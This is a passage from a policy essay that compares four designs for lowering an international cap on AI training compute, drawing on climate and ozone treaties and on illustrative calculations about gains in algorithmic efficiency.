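The frameworks may have had more influence through legislation. California, New York and the EU have drawn on them for rules that require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The rules are good evidence that voluntary pledges can prepare the way for law, but a legal duty to publish a framework is far less restrictive than a limit on training.

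### Four ways to lower a cap

Starting from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a simple calculation with two illustrative rates of decline shows how much depends on what happens when governments do nothing.

| Rule | Cap after three years | Effective compute if efficiency triples yearly | Effective compute if efficiency rises sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap stays fixed | 10²⁴ FLOP | 27 times the original | 216 times |
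| Cap falls 20% a year | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 14 times | 111 times |
| Cap halves every six months | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | 0.4 times | 3.4 times |

The judgements below on the four designs are inferences from these figures and from the earlier cases.

#### Self-set national caps

Letting each state choose its own cap would be the easiest design to adopt, and it could start the reporting that a stricter agreement needs. The main objection is that a government can set its cap above any training run it plans, much as China and India set targets above their expected emissions.

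A ratchet would not fix this. A government that cut its cap by 20 per cent a year could truthfully say it had nearly halved the limit in three years, even though effective compute had grown at least 14-fold. The ratchet would have to apply to effective compute, which would require states to agree on how fast methods were improving.

#### Renegotiation at fixed intervals

States could instead agree on a common cap and renegotiate it on set dates, which lets each side trade its own restraint for the other's. However, if the talks fail, the cap either expires, as Kyoto's targets did, or stays at the same level and allows stronger models over time. A state that expects to gain from stronger models can therefore benefit from stalling the talks.

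Renegotiating more often would reduce the damage from each failure but create more chances to fail. Governments at Antalya could not even agree to continue a series of dialogues on cutting emissions. Periodic talks are better suited to questions that change slowly, such as who belongs to the agreement and how inspectors count operations.

#### A technical body or a majority vote

Experts or a voting council could change the cap within weeks, and the Montreal Protocol shows that states will sometimes accept limits on which they could be outvoted. But neither the United States nor China is likely to let others decide what it sees as a national security matter, and either could leave if outvoted.

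Stronger penalties for leaving would only partly help. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to a state that left, as parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders. This would be a serious threat to most countries but a weaker one to the United States or China, which both have their own chip designers.

A technical body would be easier to accept if it only measured progress and the treaty fixed in advance what followed:

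*New cap = original cap ÷ measured gain in algorithmic efficiency*

Al Ramiah and colleagues' idea of tying the threshold to capability tests is close to this. Governments would then argue about the tests instead, and the experts would face pressure to find a small gain.

#### A default downward schedule

The cap could also fall automatically unless governments agreed to stop it. The Montreal Protocol's original 50 per cent cut in CFCs worked this way, and the EU's carbon cap does too.

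A cap that tightens by default best fits the climate record, because delay would no longer help the state that wants a looser limit. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can block a cut. If the cap instead halved every six months unless both agreed to slow it, either could block the slowdown. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, effective compute would then grow 3.4-fold in three years, compared with 216-fold under a fixed cap.

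The main objection is that nobody knows how fast the cap should fall. A schedule that is too slow gives false reassurance, while one that is too fast bans harmless training and gives states a reason to leave. A fast schedule could also lower the cap more quickly than inspectors can adapt. After three years of halving, 16 chips that once took about two years to reach the cap would take 11 days. A technical body could correct the rate as evidence came in, but only within limits that governments had already accepted.

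A schedule would also remain open to political pressure, as the EU's plans to slow the fall in its carbon cap show. If the United States and China both came under pressure from their AI industries, they could agree to suspend the cuts, and no other state could stop them.
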